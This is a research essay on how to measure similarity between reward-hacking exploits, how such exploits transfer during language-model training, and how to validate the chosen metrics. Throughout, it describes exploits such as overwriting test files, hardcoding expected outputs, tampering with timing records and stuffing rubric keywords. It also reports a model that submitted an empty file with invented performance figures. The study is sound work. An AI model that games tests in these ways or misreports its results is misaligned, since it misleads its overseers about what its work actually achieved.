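For exploits, pᵢⱼ would be how often a model trained on loophole i exploits loophole j, and pᵢᵢ how often it exploits the loophole it was trained on. Suppose a model trained on i exploits j in 60% of attempts, a model trained on j exploits i in 30%, and the two exploit their own trained loopholes in 90% and 80%. Then

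sᵢⱼ = √(0.6 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.8)) = √0.25 = 0.5

Besides averaging the two directions, this formula can correct for differences in how hard loopholes are to exploit. Suppose each frequency is the product of how strongly training on i took hold, how easy j is to exploit, and a similarity that is the same in both directions and equals 1 between a loophole and itself. The strength and ease of each loophole then appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel, and the formula returns the similarity exactly. A judge would no longer seem far from everything just because it is hard to fool. That removes one of the worst faults of a fitted distance, as long as difficulty does act as a multiplier.

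However, the formula does not show how much transfer occurs in each direction. Frequencies of 90% in one direction and 20% in the other also give 0.5, as do 30% and 60%. If the frequency in one direction is zero, the similarity is zero, however high the other is. Developers who worry that a harmless exploit will lead to a serious one need to know how often transfer occurs in that direction, and transfer from the serious exploit to the harmless one is no substitute.

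Experimenters must also decide which numbers to put into Shepard's formula. In the study of code gaming and sycophancy described earlier, the two transfer rates were nearly equal, but sycophancy was about twice as frequent as code gaming after training, largely because the model was already sycophantic beforehand. Shepard's formula uses frequencies, so the similarity it gives would partly reflect how the model behaved before training. Using transfer rates instead avoids this problem, but if training on one exploit makes another rarer, the product under the square root may be negative, and the formula then gives no answer.

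We can test whether the asymmetry is safe to discard. If it comes only from the strength of training and the ease of each loophole, then for any three loopholes i, j and k, the product of the transfer frequencies from i to j, j to k and k to i must equal the product in the reverse direction. Seven loopholes form 21 pairs, and the two directions can differ in each pair. If the assumption is right, six adjustable ratios explain all 21 differences, which leaves 15 conditions that the data may violate.

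Suppose three exploits are arranged in a circle. Each transfers to the next at 60% and to the previous one at 20%, and each model exploits its own loophole at 80%. Multiplying the three transfer rates around the circle gives 0.216 in one direction and 0.008 in the other, so the assumption is badly wrong. Shepard's formula still gives 0.43 for all three pairs, and the map is an equilateral triangle.

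People's confusions are often asymmetric too. Chater and Vitányi (2018), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, note that people mistake complex things for simple ones more often than the reverse, remembering wobbly street plans as having right angles and mauve as bright red. Chater and Vitányi attribute this to memory quickly losing complex details, not to an essential feature of the cognitive system, and assume that distance is symmetrical. That assumption is reasonable if the asymmetry is incidental, but it is riskier for exploits. A model that learns a difficult exploit may pick up skills that also work for easy ones, while learning an easy exploit teaches it nothing about the difficult ones.

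### The shape of the curve

Shepard proposed that generalization typically decays exponentially with psychological distance d. Chater and Vitányi point out that a Gaussian curve, with the response proportional to e^(−d²) instead of e^(−d), fits many sets of confusion data better. They suggest that the curve may be Gaussian when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart and exponential otherwise.

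With only one gradient, an experimenter can turn the Gaussian into an exponential by squaring the distances. A map makes this harder. If B is halfway between A and C on a line, the distances might be 1, 1 and 2. Their squares are 1, 1 and 4, and no three points in any ordinary space have those distances. The squared distances therefore cannot form a map, so an experimenter could use data to test the shape of the curve.

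Twenty-one pairs of loopholes would probably not be enough data. Chater and Vitányi say that comparisons between curves are often inconclusive even with very large data sets, and that standard methods can favour a family of curves because it is more flexible. The exponential does well against a power law in an analysis that accounts for flexibility, but as far as they knew, nobody had applied such methods to confusion data.

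Steven Frank has a more basic objection to treating the exponential as a discovery about minds. In Frank (2018), *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, he starts from the idea that adding a constant to a scale shouldn't change the information in it, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. If f(x) is the response at distance x, then a shift of the scale by α should only multiply the response by some number κ that depends on α:

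f(x + α) = κ(α) · f(x)

For a very small shift ε, κ is close to 1 and can be written as 1 − λε, while f(x + ε) is approximately f(x) + εf′(x). Setting the two sides equal gives

f′(x) = −λf(x)

and the solution is f(x) = ke^(−λx), the exponential curve. If transfer halves between distances 0 and 10, for example, it must also halve between 40 and 50. Frank also shows the converse, that an exponential curve always has this property, and he derives the Gaussian as a special case for distances that combine several dimensions. He concludes that assumptions about information, complexity or multidimensional scaling are superfluous for explaining the exponential form.

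The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't follow that every sensible distance gives an exponential curve. Unlike temperature in Celsius, distance has a natural zero, where two items are identical. An experimenter who counted the differences between loopholes might find that transfer was 60/(1 + d), which falls by half between 0 and 1 but only by a third between 1 and 2, and the count would still be valid. The experimenter could get an exponential by using ln(1 + d) as the distance instead. Frank's argument is strong here, because the exponential would come from the choice of scale. But his argument does not explain why one scale should fit gradients from seven trained exploits, or why the loopholes should fit on a plane.

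### Exploits as points in a space

Chater and Vitányi mainly question the space itself. They doubt that a point in a Euclidean space can represent a bird, let alone the plot of *Hamlet*, because a description of a bird must specify how the beak, eyes and claws are arranged, and which of them is yellow. Exploits also have structure that two coordinates cannot express. Overwriting a test file may involve finding the file, working out what it checks and writing a replacement, and one exploit can contain another as a step.

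Chater and Vitányi replace Euclidean distance with information distance, which is the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one item into a description of the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but almost identical by this measure, because a very short program can swap black and white. They prove that a version of Shepard's law then holds with overwhelming probability for items picked at random, provided the confusion probabilities are computable.

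Information distance would avoid the circularity because it doesn't use responses. But Chater and Vitányi call it an ideal notion that ignores the limits of any real cognitive system. It also can't be calculated by any algorithm in every case. And a theorem about randomly picked items gives little assurance about seven loopholes that an experimenter chose because they were interesting.

A more practical reply is that the experimenter need not assume beforehand that exploits fit in a Euclidean space. If they have too much structure for a plane, the stress will be high and the map will do no better than maps of shuffled data. A low stress would show that any structure the plane can't capture makes little difference to how these exploits transfer.

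Even a good map of the distances between exploits covers only training on a single exploit. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) observe in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* that Shepard's original formulation applied only to generalization from a single stimulus to a single new one. Reward-hacking experiments often train on several exploits together. The distances from exploits A and G do not determine whether a model trained on both would transfer to the loopholes between them, or learn what the two have in common and transfer much further than either alone would suggest.

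### Fitted distances as descriptions and tools

An experimenter who only wants to describe the results needs none of these tests. A table of 42 transfer rates is hard to read, and a map that places loopholes close together when transfer between them was high summarizes it compactly. This is no more circular than summarizing geographic distances in a map.

Fitted distances can also help people choose what to train on. In Taskonomy (2018), the standard example from computer vision, Amir Zamir and colleagues trained a network for each of 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. They measured how well the features learned for one task worked for another, and used the results to choose which tasks to train on directly when labelled data were scarce. For a set of 10 tasks, they reported needing roughly two-thirds less labelled data than training each one separately, with nearly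 the same performance. Their measure of task similarity comes entirely from transfer, and it is directional, so it keeps differences between the two directions that a symmetrical map would lose.

A developer could use exploit transfer in the same way. If training on two of the seven exploits spread to almost all the others, while training on the other five hardly spread, the developer could reasonably look for those two first in a training environment. This reasoning relies on the measured rates, so it would be just as good if nobody knew why those two exploits spread.

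This use does not support the further claim that the other five spread little because they are unlike the rest. It also does not show that transfer generally falls with distance, or that a steep fall on the resulting plot is a sign of exploit heuristics. Zamir and colleagues could save labelled data without settling what makes two visual tasks similar. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned a heuristic or seeks reward has to settle what makes two loopholes similar, and the distance's usefulness in choosing training tasks is not evidence about that.

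## How different similarity metrics reorder the same loopholes

Defining distance independently of observed transfer avoids circularity, but it leaves many metrics to choose from. Two experimenters could each fix a sensible metric before training begins, plot the same transfer rates against it, and get curves that slope in different directions.

### The main kinds of metric

A taxonomy is perhaps the most obvious source of distances. It sorts exploits into nested categories, and the distance between two exploits is the number of levels up to the first category that contains both.

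A feature metric counts how many items two exploits differ on in a checklist of facts about the mechanism under attack. The items can be weighted in ways like those described earlier, and the count can be asymmetric. Medin and colleagues describe a model by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which features unique to the subject of a comparison count for more than features unique to the thing it is compared with. This would explain why people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

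Embeddings need less human judgement. A language model turns a piece of text or code into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual distance between two lists u and v is

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u||v|)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The experimenter has to choose what to embed, which might be a one-line description, the exploit's code or the whole transcript. Most of a transcript is about the task, so two unrelated exploits in payroll programs may come out closer than the same exploit in a payroll program and a chess engine.

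Compression distance is a practical substitute for the information distance of Chater and Vitányi. If C(x) is the length of a file x after an ordinary program has compressed it, and xy is the two files joined together, then

d = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Files with a lot in common compress well together, which makes the compression distance between them small even if the shared content is irrelevant to the exploit. For example, two scripts might each compress to 1,050 bytes, 1,000 of which come from the same standard set-up code. Together they might compress to 1,100 bytes, giving a distance of 50/1,050, or about 0.05, even if the code that carries out the two exploits has nothing in common.

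Expert ratings are simpler to collect. People who know the field score each pair of loopholes, and the experimenter averages their scores. The wording of the question matters, though. Medin and colleagues compared people's choices of which figure was more similar to a standard with their choices of which was more different from it. The correlation would be −1 if the two questions were exact opposites, but it was −0.67 for one set of figures and −0.70 for another. People tended to choose some figures as both more similar and more different.

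Finally, an experimenter can use the internal representations of the model under study. They give the model many prompts for each loophole and record the activity of one of its layers, so that each loophole becomes a cloud of points. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, describe several ways to compare such clouds for sets of images. One of them fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cloud and calculates the Fréchet distance between the two. In one dimension, the square of this distance is

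d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the centre of a cloud and σ its spread. Because these distances come from the model itself, they may be closer to whatever governs its behaviour than a human checklist is. They also depend on the choice of layer, and if the experimenter records them after training, the transfer may already have affected them.

### Disagreements between taxonomies

Published taxonomies group exploits differently, even though they look like the safest of these options because researchers build them to describe exploits and publish them before anyone else's experiment.

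*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations, some of which contain reward hacks. Its taxonomy has 54 categories in 10 groups, under four branches for exploits of the test suite, code quality, information sources and the runtime environment. Counting the levels from two categories up to the first one they share gives a distance of 1 within a group, 2 within a branch and 3 otherwise, so each of the 1,431 pairs of categories has one of only three distances.

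A model can write a table of the expected outputs into its code, embed unexplained numbers in a formula, or fill a cache with the expected results before the tests run. All three exploits put a ready-made value where a calculation should be, yet they are as far apart as possible because they belong to different branches. The table of expected outputs is at distance 1 from type coercion, which takes advantage of a programming language that treats the text "5" as equal to the number 5. These distances are much better suited to comparing what exploits target than to comparing what the model has to do.

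Deshpande and colleagues also divide exploits into syntactic ones, which abuse the mechanics of evaluation, and semantic ones, which subvert the intent behind a requirement. Modifying a test and exploiting its timing are both syntactic, although the tree mostly puts timing exploits in the branch for the running environment. Poorly structured code and the use of leaked information are both semantic, although they come from different branches. So even within one paper, the distance between two exploits depends on which classification the experimenter picks.

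Other researchers let categories overlap. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 records of models hacking tasks at a computer terminal and gave each record one or more of 11 labels. The labels add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 per record. With overlapping labels there is no tree to climb, but an experimenter could use the Jaccard distance:

d = 1 − (labels in common) / (labels that either record has)

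A record labelled "hollow-implementation" and "output-spoofing" would then be at a distance of 2/3 from one labelled "hollow-implementation" and "binary-hijacking". Hollow implementation, which means passing the tests without any real logic, applies to 62% of the records. Two random records would share this label 38% of the time, so it makes many exploits look alike. An experimenter could reasonably give common labels less weight, which would change the distances again.

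The two schemes also group exploits differently. Bercovich and colleagues put dead code, which a program never uses, under keyword gaming because it is meant to satisfy an automatic check of the program's text. TRACE treats it as a way to game test coverage, along with skipping error handling that no test examines. Bercovich and colleagues also group manipulated timers with manipulated scores, while TRACE groups longer test timeouts with deleted tests.

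A single exploit can be hard to place even within one scheme. About 39% of the instances in TRACE have several types of hack. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) sorts runs into six categories and uses a fixed order of precedence to pick one primary category when they overlap. In one run, a model read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never loaded the trained model file, and submitted an empty file along with invented performance figures. Thaman classifies this as sequence manipulation (skipping required steps). It would fit at least two other labels under the definitions in *Terminal Wrench*, one for reading the verifier and one for fabricating outputs.

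These differences change which loophole is nearer in the running example, in which training taught a model to overwrite a test file (A). TRACE puts overwriting tests and returning stored answers (B) in the same branch. Altering a timing record (E) would be in a different branch if it were grouped with most of the other timing exploits, so B would be nearer to A than E is. Thaman defines tampering as changing code or state that matters to the evaluation, which covers both A and E, and puts stored answers under special-casing, so E is nearer to A than B is. An experimenter who adopted either taxonomy in advance would have a distance that is independent of observed transfer, but the two taxonomies would give opposite predictions about whether B or E should show more transfer.

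Agreement on how to categorize exploits does not establish how similar they are. The three software engineers who checked TRACE agreed well about which categories fitted, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they could agree perfectly that one exploit is a stored answer and another a poisoned cache without having any view on how similar the two are.

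### Three orderings of the same transfer rates

The table lists the six loopholes from the running example in three orders, each from nearest to A to furthest from it. For each order, it shows the average transfer rate of the two nearest loopholes, the middle two and the two furthest. The orders, the transfer rates and the metrics that might produce the orders are all invented.

| Invented order | Possible metric | Near | Middle | Far |
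|---|---|---|---|---|
| B C D E F G | Shared features, mainly what the grader measures | 55 | 35 | 15 |
| G B C F D E | Embeddings of whole transcripts | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| E F B C D G | Expert ratings of damage to the grader | 25 | 55 | 25 |

A feature metric could easily give the falling curve. Stored answers (B), an early exit (C) and an object that compares equal to everything (D) all defeat correctness tests, just as overwriting the test file does. The timing record (E) is a different measurement, and the language-model judge (F) and the rubric (G) apply to prose.

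Transcript embeddings could produce the flat curve if the keyword-stuffing task happened to ask for a written guide to a test suite, because its transcript would then share a lot of vocabulary with one about overwriting a test file. The rank correlation between distance and transfer is +0.03, so distance is practically useless for predicting transfer here.

The curve that rises and then falls could come from experts who rate how far each exploit corrupts the grader itself. On that scale, altering a timing record and manipulating a judge rank close to overwriting a test. Stored answers, early exits and strange objects rank lower because they leave the grader intact and feed it something misleading. Keyword stuffing ranks lowest because it only adds terms the grader rewards.

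Three researchers with the same model and the same six transfer results could reach different conclusions by using different similarity metrics. One using the feature metric would probably report an exploit heuristic about software tests. One using the embeddings might report reward-seeking, since the average transfer is the same at every distance. One using the experts' ratings would wonder why transfer is low for the exploits most similar to the one the model learned.

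The claim of reward-seeking is the easiest to fault, because transfer is very uneven even though the averages are flat. The near pair combines rates of 10 and 60, and the middle pair 50 and 20. A reward-seeker that was equally able to exploit all six loopholes should not vary so much. The second model in the running example had rates between 58 and 62, so its curve would be almost flat in any order. A flat curve stays flat under every metric only if the individual rates are nearly equal, so researchers should plot those rates as well as the averages.

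Other conclusions hold under any similarity metric because they don't depend on distance. Exploitation rose on all six loopholes, by 35 points on average, and it rose 50 points more for stored answers than for keyword stuffing. The claim that transfer falls as similarity falls is much less robust because it depends on the metric used.

Counting the possible groupings shows how fragile the pattern is. There are 90 ways to divide six loopholes into a near, a middle and a far pair. With these rates, 10 of them give averages that fall at both steps, 10 give averages that rise at both, and six give three equal averages. In 48, just over half, the middle pair has the highest or the lowest average. A metric unrelated to transfer would therefore produce a hump or a dip more often than not, so an experimenter who finds one should not hurry to explain it.

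### Stretching and reordering

Monotone changes of metric, such as squaring every distance or taking its logarithm, are much less serious. They keep the loopholes in the same order, so a curve that falls at every step will still do so, and the rank correlation stays the same.

The shape of the transfer curve depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. If loopholes B, C, D, E, F and G are at distances 1 to 6, in that order, the transfer rates fall in a straight line. If each distance is instead double the one before, running from 2 to 64, the rates drop quickly at first and then level off. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, weakens from −1 to −0.91. At distances of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 9, 9.1 and 9.2, the same rates form two clusters with a wide gap, and a reader could easily imagine a boundary there at which the heuristic stops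 working. The order of the distances is therefore enough to support a claim that transfer falls, but a claim that it collapses beyond a certain point or fades gradually needs distances whose sizes are meaningful.

Even stretching the distances can distort the results when researchers average over bands of distance. In the flat order, G B C F D E, squaring distances of 1 to 6 gives 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. Three bands of equal width, each 12 units, then contain three loopholes, one and two. Their averages are 40, 20 and 35, which creates a dip even though the order of the loopholes has not changed. Bands with equal numbers of loopholes avoid this problem because only the order determines which loopholes go into each band.

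An experimenter who reports a rank correlation doesn't need to choose among similarity metrics that put the loopholes in the same order. But if the metrics order the loopholes differently, the curve of transfer against similarity can rise under one metric and fall under another. The experimenter then has to explain why one metric is better, whichever statistic they report.

### Peak shift

A gradient that rises before it falls can also be real, as in the effect psychologists call peak shift. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometres, as Guttman and Kalish had done. He also showed some of the birds a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, and gave them nothing for pecking at it. When he then tested these birds on a range of wavelengths, they pecked most at around 540 nanometres, a wavelength he had never rewarded.

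The traditional explanation, from Kenneth Spence, is that the birds learned two things. The reward created a tendency to peck that was strongest at 550, the lack of reward created a tendency not to peck that was strongest at 560, and behaviour reflected the difference between them. With some invented numbers, the response to a light x nanometres above 550 might be

response = 100e^(−x²/400) − 60e^(−(x − 10)²/400)

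This gives 53 at 550, the rewarded wavelength, 60 at 545, 56 at 540 and 18 at 560. The second tendency reduces pecking on both sides of 550, but less on the side further from 560, so the peak moves in that direction. This result depends on the curves having rounded tops. If both were exponentials with the same rate of decay, which come to a sharp point, the peak would be lower but stay at 550.

Something similar could happen with exploits. Training might reward overwriting a test file while a monitor penalizes any change to a timing record. The model might then avoid E and exploits like it, and use B and C more. If the experimenter ordered the loopholes by damage to the grader, transfer would be low for the nearest pair and high for the next, as in the third row of the table. The metric could still be good despite this pattern.

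However, peak shift is easy to miss on a plot of transfer against distance, because distance has no direction. In the invented formula, the response is 53 at 550, averages 49 at 545 and 555, and averages 37 at 540 and 560. These values fall with distance from 550, so the plot doesn't show the shift. It would show up as a hump only if most of the nearby loopholes lay on the penalized side.

Hanson could tell that training had caused the shift because responses in his control group, birds that had never seen the unrewarded light during training, peaked at 550 on the same axis. The equivalent control for exploits is a model trained on A without the penalty. If transfer to the nearest loopholes is still low in that model, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the metric, though those loopholes may also just be hard to exploit.

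Training a separate model on each of several exploits provides a check on the metric. If E is close to A, every other loophole must be about as far from E as from A, so models trained on B, C, D, F and G should each transfer to A and E at about the same rate. Suppose the model trained on B transfers at 60 points to A and 15 to E, and the others show the same imbalance. Either E is hard to exploit, which Shepard's formula can roughly correct for, or the metric wrongly placed E next to A. If all these models do transfer to A and E at about the same rate, the distance looks sound, and the hump probably comes from something particular to training on A.

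### Similarity and its respects

Three reasonable metrics give three different orders, which fits Nelson Goodman's view that similarity means little until someone specifies the respects in which things are similar. Medin and colleagues note that he compared similarity with motion because both need a frame of reference. If Mary says that John is like Bill, we may not know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. Once she has, the word "similar" tells us nothing more, and Goodman considered it little more than "a blank to be filled".

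Murphy and Medin made a related argument about concepts in 1985. Because feature weights shift with context, they thought the real explanation lay in whatever determines which features count. They saw similarity as at least as much a result of this as a cause.

This objection applies with some force to exploits. Suppose a model that learned to overwrite a test file rarely stuffs in keywords on a rubric task. That the model had learned to look for files it could edit, and the rubric task offered none, is a better explanation than that the two exploits are unlike each other. It doesn't rely on similarity, and it predicts that transfer should rise if the experimenter puts the rubric in an editable file.

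Medin himself later defended similarity, with Goldstone and Gentner. They accept that it is highly flexible but argue that it changes systematically, because the act of comparison helps determine which respects matter. One of their examples comes from Tversky, who asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Poland drew attention to the division between communist and non-communist countries, while Norway made geography more prominent. A separate group had sorted the same countries into pairs, and their sorting predicted the change.

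Expert ratings of loopholes could shift in the same way. In a set of mostly coding exploits, raters might notice which ones tamper with the grader and put E close to A. If the experimenter added a few more exploits of language-model judges, raters might mainly notice the difference between code and prose, and B, C and D would all seem close to A. An experimenter should therefore fix the whole set of loopholes before collecting ratings and be wary of reusing ratings from another set.

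Medin and colleagues also argue that people match things by the roles of their parts, not just by counting the properties they share. In A the model changes a file that the grader reads, and in E it changes a record that the grader reads. The exploits are alike because the file and the record play the same role, which a count of shared words could easily miss.

Their best answer to Goodman is that when two things are alike in many ways, we can reasonably guess that they share properties nobody has checked, whereas we can infer very little else from a single named property they share. Experimenters want a distance between loopholes so they can make this kind of prediction. Replacing the distance with a single respect would help only if they already knew which respect controlled the transfer.

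I think this supports treating similarity as a regular feature of human judgement, but it doesn't show that human judgement predicts transfer in a model. In one of the studies that Medin and colleagues review, even people's own ratings of how similar two stories were varied independently of how much one story reminded them of the other. Reminding is probably a closer parallel to exploit transfer than rating is, because the model has to connect a new loophole with an old one without being shown them as a pair.

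### Evidence from transfer learning

Computer vision researchers have faced the problem of rival metrics on a large scale. They often adapt a network trained on one set of images to another set, and transferability metrics are formulas that predict how well this will work without carrying out the adaptation. Most of these metrics measure how well a network suits a new task, not how similar two tasks are, but researchers judge them as one would judge a distance between loopholes, by whether they rank the outcomes correctly.

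*How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) compared five transferability metrics in over 715,000 experiments. Each experiment combined a pool of source networks, a target dataset and a way of scoring the metrics' predictions. The researchers changed one of these components at a time and checked whether the metrics still ranked in the same order. A stability score of 1 means the ranking never changed, and 0 means there was no agreement between rankings.

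For networks that label every pixel of an image, stability was 0.60 when only the source pool changed, 0.53 when the scoring method changed, and just 0.23 when the target dataset changed. For instance, the metric LogME beat H-score on one dataset of street scenes but lost to it on another dataset. The experiments reused the same few networks, so they were not fully independent. In the pixel-labelling experiments, any two source pools for the same target shared at least six of their 11 networks, which probably made the results look more stable than they would have been with entirely new pools.

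No metric was best in general after averaging over all these variations. LogME was best in 56% of the pixel-labelling experiments, and 𝒩LEEP in only 4%. 𝒩LEEP was best in 73% of the experiments on choosing a network design for classifying whole images. A third metric did best when the researchers fixed the network and varied the target task.

In that last comparison, some target tasks had many more image classes than others, and tasks with more classes are generally harder. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore tested a baseline that only counted the classes. Its average rank correlation with the true results was 0.87, close to the 0.90 of the best metric, while LogME scored −0.78. When every task had the same number of classes, the best metric fell to 0.54 and LogME rose to 0.46. A similarity metric for loopholes could likewise score well just by ranking them by difficulty.

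Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, had already found that three leading metrics, including 𝒩LEEP, favoured tasks with fewer classes. They also showed that how good a metric appears can depend on how people calculate it. H-score had become a standard baseline for newer metrics, but the usual calculation was unreliable with few images and many internal features. On simulated data it gave values about 75 times too large. A better statistical estimate of the same quantity raised H-score's correlation with real transfer by up to 80 percentage points and made it competitive with LogME. An experimenter who measured loopholes by a model's internal activity, with a few dozen prompts for each and thousands of features, would face the same difficulty, and a poor result might be due more to the estimate than to the metric.

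It also matters what a metric is supposed to predict. Sorkhei and colleagues tested 23 metrics on 16 datasets, in over 42,000 experiments, and distinguished two targets. Absolute performance is the accuracy of the adapted network. Relative performance is the share of that accuracy that came from the earlier training:

(accuracy with earlier training − accuracy without it) / accuracy with earlier training

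A network that reaches 90% accuracy with earlier training and 81% without it has a relative performance of 0.10. One that reaches 60% with earlier training and 30% without it has a relative performance of 0.50, so it benefited more even though it ended up less accurate.

Metrics that predicted absolute performance well often predicted relative performance badly, and vice versa. When both the images and the task changed, the distances between sets of images tended to predict absolute performance in the wrong direction, but most of them predicted relative performance fairly well. When only the network's design changed, 𝒩LEEP was the best existing predictor of absolute performance, while nearly all the existing metrics failed on relative performance. Only k-nearest neighbours, the method Sorkhei and colleagues proposed, kept a positive correlation throughout. It classifies each image by the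 labels of the images that the unadapted network represents most similarly, and uses the resulting accuracy as the prediction.

Image classification is too different from reward hacking for these rankings to show which metric would suit loopholes. But the difference between the two targets also applies to reward hacking. How often a model uses an exploit after training is an absolute measure, while the transfer rate, as a rise from an earlier level, is closer to a relative one. The two can diverge, as they did for sycophancy and code gaming. A metric could predict the final frequencies well just by reflecting what the model did before training, yet be useless for predicting transfer.

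## Validating a similarity metric on independent data

Whether a distance is independent or fitted depends on which transfer results it is compared with. For example, if an experimenter fits feature weights to the six transfer rates from overwriting a test file (A), the distances could still be independent of the rates from a model trained later on keyword stuffing (G).

To check whether a metric is independent of the transfer results, the experimenter can list everything that went into it, including the descriptions of the loopholes, the features and their weights, the category boundaries, and the decision to use this metric at all. They then ask whether each item would have been different if the transfer rates had been different. A distance computed from a taxonomy that someone else published before the experiment would have been the same whatever the rates were. But if the experimenter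 had already seen the rates when they abandoned embeddings as uninformative, their choice of a replacement metric might have depended on those rates.

### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest design, the experimenter predicts transfer for new pairings of loopholes already used to fit the metric. With seven loopholes, for example, they might fit the metric to 20 of the 21 pairs and then predict transfer for the last one. Each loophole in that pair has already appeared in five of the fitted pairs.

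It is better to test the metric on loopholes that were not used to fit it. The experimenter might fit feature weights to the transfer observed among loopholes A, B, C and D, then use those weights to calculate distances for E, F and G. This requires a metric that can place a new loophole without transfer results for that loophole. Metrics based on features or embeddings can do this, but a map produced by multidimensional scaling can't.

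Also changing the model or the training method shows whether the distances describe the loopholes or only one model's behavior. The new model has to transfer often enough to test the metric. If all of its transfer rates are near zero, their order is mostly noise, and failing to predict that order is little evidence against the metric. After EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types, one model exploited unseen types about a quarter of the time without being prompted to, and another did so less than 5% of the time.

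In the strongest design, the experimenter publishes the distances before anyone trains a model for the transfer experiment. Readers can then check that the experimenter didn't change a weight or switch metrics after seeing the results. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions about discovery in advance for the same reason. Other teams can also test the published distances on their own models. This design makes the test fair, but it doesn't make the metric any more likely to pass.

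| Design | What is new in the test | What could still produce a false success |
|---|---|---|
| Other pairs of the same loopholes | The pairings | Facts about single loopholes, such as how easy each one is |
| Wholly unseen loopholes | The loopholes | Near-copies of the old loopholes, or one model's habits |
| Another model or training method | The model or its training | Choices the experimenter made after seeing some results |
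| Distances published before any transfer training | All the transfer results | Ease of discovery, or results known from earlier experiments |

Experimenters should usually combine these designs. For example, testing a second model only on the old loopholes is less convincing than it looks, because an exploit that is easy for one model is probably easy for the other.

### Leaving out whole loopholes

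An invented case shows why the weakest design is so weak. Suppose similarity has no effect on transfer. Each loophole has a number e for how readily models take up its exploit, and the transfer rate between two loopholes, written as a fraction, is

tᵢⱼ = eᵢ × eⱼ

Let e be 0.9 for overwriting a test file (A), 0.8 for returning stored answers (B), 0.5 for swaying a judge (F) and 0.2 for stuffing in keywords (G). Transfer is then 0.45 between A and F, 0.16 between B and G, and 0.10 between F and G. An experimenter who has left out the pair A and B can recover it from the other three:

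t(A, B) = 0.45 × 0.16 / 0.10 = 0.72

This is exactly right, since 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72. The experimenter could also present the result as a distance, d = −ln t. Each loophole then has its own constant, and the distance between two loopholes is the sum of their constants. This distance satisfies every axiom of a mathematical metric and predicts left-out pairs perfectly, but it contains no information about resemblance.

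If the experimenter leaves out all the pairs that include G, the trick fails, because nothing in the remaining pairs reveals G's number.

Biologists encountered this problem when training programs to predict which proteins interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte, who sorted test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins had appeared in training. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* warns that leaving out random pairs generally makes a method look too good, since most test pairs then consist of two items that also appear in the training data. In *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the training and test data had no pairs in common, but they still shared individual proteins, which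 caused "a huge bias". The
 study fixed this by training only on pairs in which neither protein occurred in the test set.

The effect can account for nearly all of a program's apparent skill. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* compares programs that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given molecule. The best program was right 93% of the time on the original division of the data, but only 73% of the time on the strictest division, which is no better than always answering "no".

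Setting aside whole loopholes quickly reduces the number of pairs available for fitting and testing. With seven loopholes, setting aside three leaves six pairs for fitting and three for testing, and the other 12 pairs mix a loophole used for fitting with one set aside. Splitting EleutherAI's 26 exploit types in half would give 78 pairs on each side and 169 mixed pairs. An experimenter can still report results for the mixed pairs, but should keep them separate.

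A loophole left out of the fitting data may still be a near-copy of one that was included. If the fitting data include overwriting a test file, then deleting a line from that file is hardly a new exploit. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes software that addresses this problem in biological data by using clustering to find splits with less leakage. With a few dozen loopholes, an experimenter can group them into families by hand and leave out whole families. This takes a judgement about similarity, but only a coarse one. A mistaken grouping may make the test too easy or too hard, but the metric can still fail it.

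### Hidden leaks and how to check for them

Internal representations from a model already trained on exploits may reflect the transfer itself. To check for this, the experimenter can compute the distances from the model both before and after training. If the later distances agree better with transfer, the improvement is suspect, and only the earlier distances count as a prediction.

The leak can also come through a second model. In a later study, EleutherAI looked for early signs of which exploits a model would learn. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on the test exploits, had the copy write out reasoning, and gave the beginnings of that reasoning to the original model. This is reasonable for an early-warning system, which can be built for known exploits, but in a test of similarity those exploits would no longer count as unseen. To check for this kind of leak, researchers can list every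 model that contributed to a distance, along with the exploits in its training data.

Expert raters may already know how a transfer experiment turned out and find it hard to ignore, so it is better to use raters who haven't seen the results. To measure how much this knowledge affects ratings, an experimenter could tell one group that transfer between two loopholes was high and another that it was low, compare their similarity ratings, and tell them the truth afterwards. A language model used as a judge may have been trained on published results. If it predicts the transfer rates of published experiments much more accurately than those of similar unpublished ones, it has probably memorized the published results.

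Researchers often have good reasons to change category boundaries as they learn more about their material. In the later study, EleutherAI divided its exploit types into 14 for training and 10 for testing, and dropped two because they typically produced low-quality problems. If researchers made the same decision after seeing the results, they could remove the two types that didn't fit the expected relationship between similarity and transfer. An experimenter should keep a dated copy of the original categories and run the analysis on both versions. If only the revised categories match the observed transfer, the experimenter should treat that match as a hypothesis for the next experiment.

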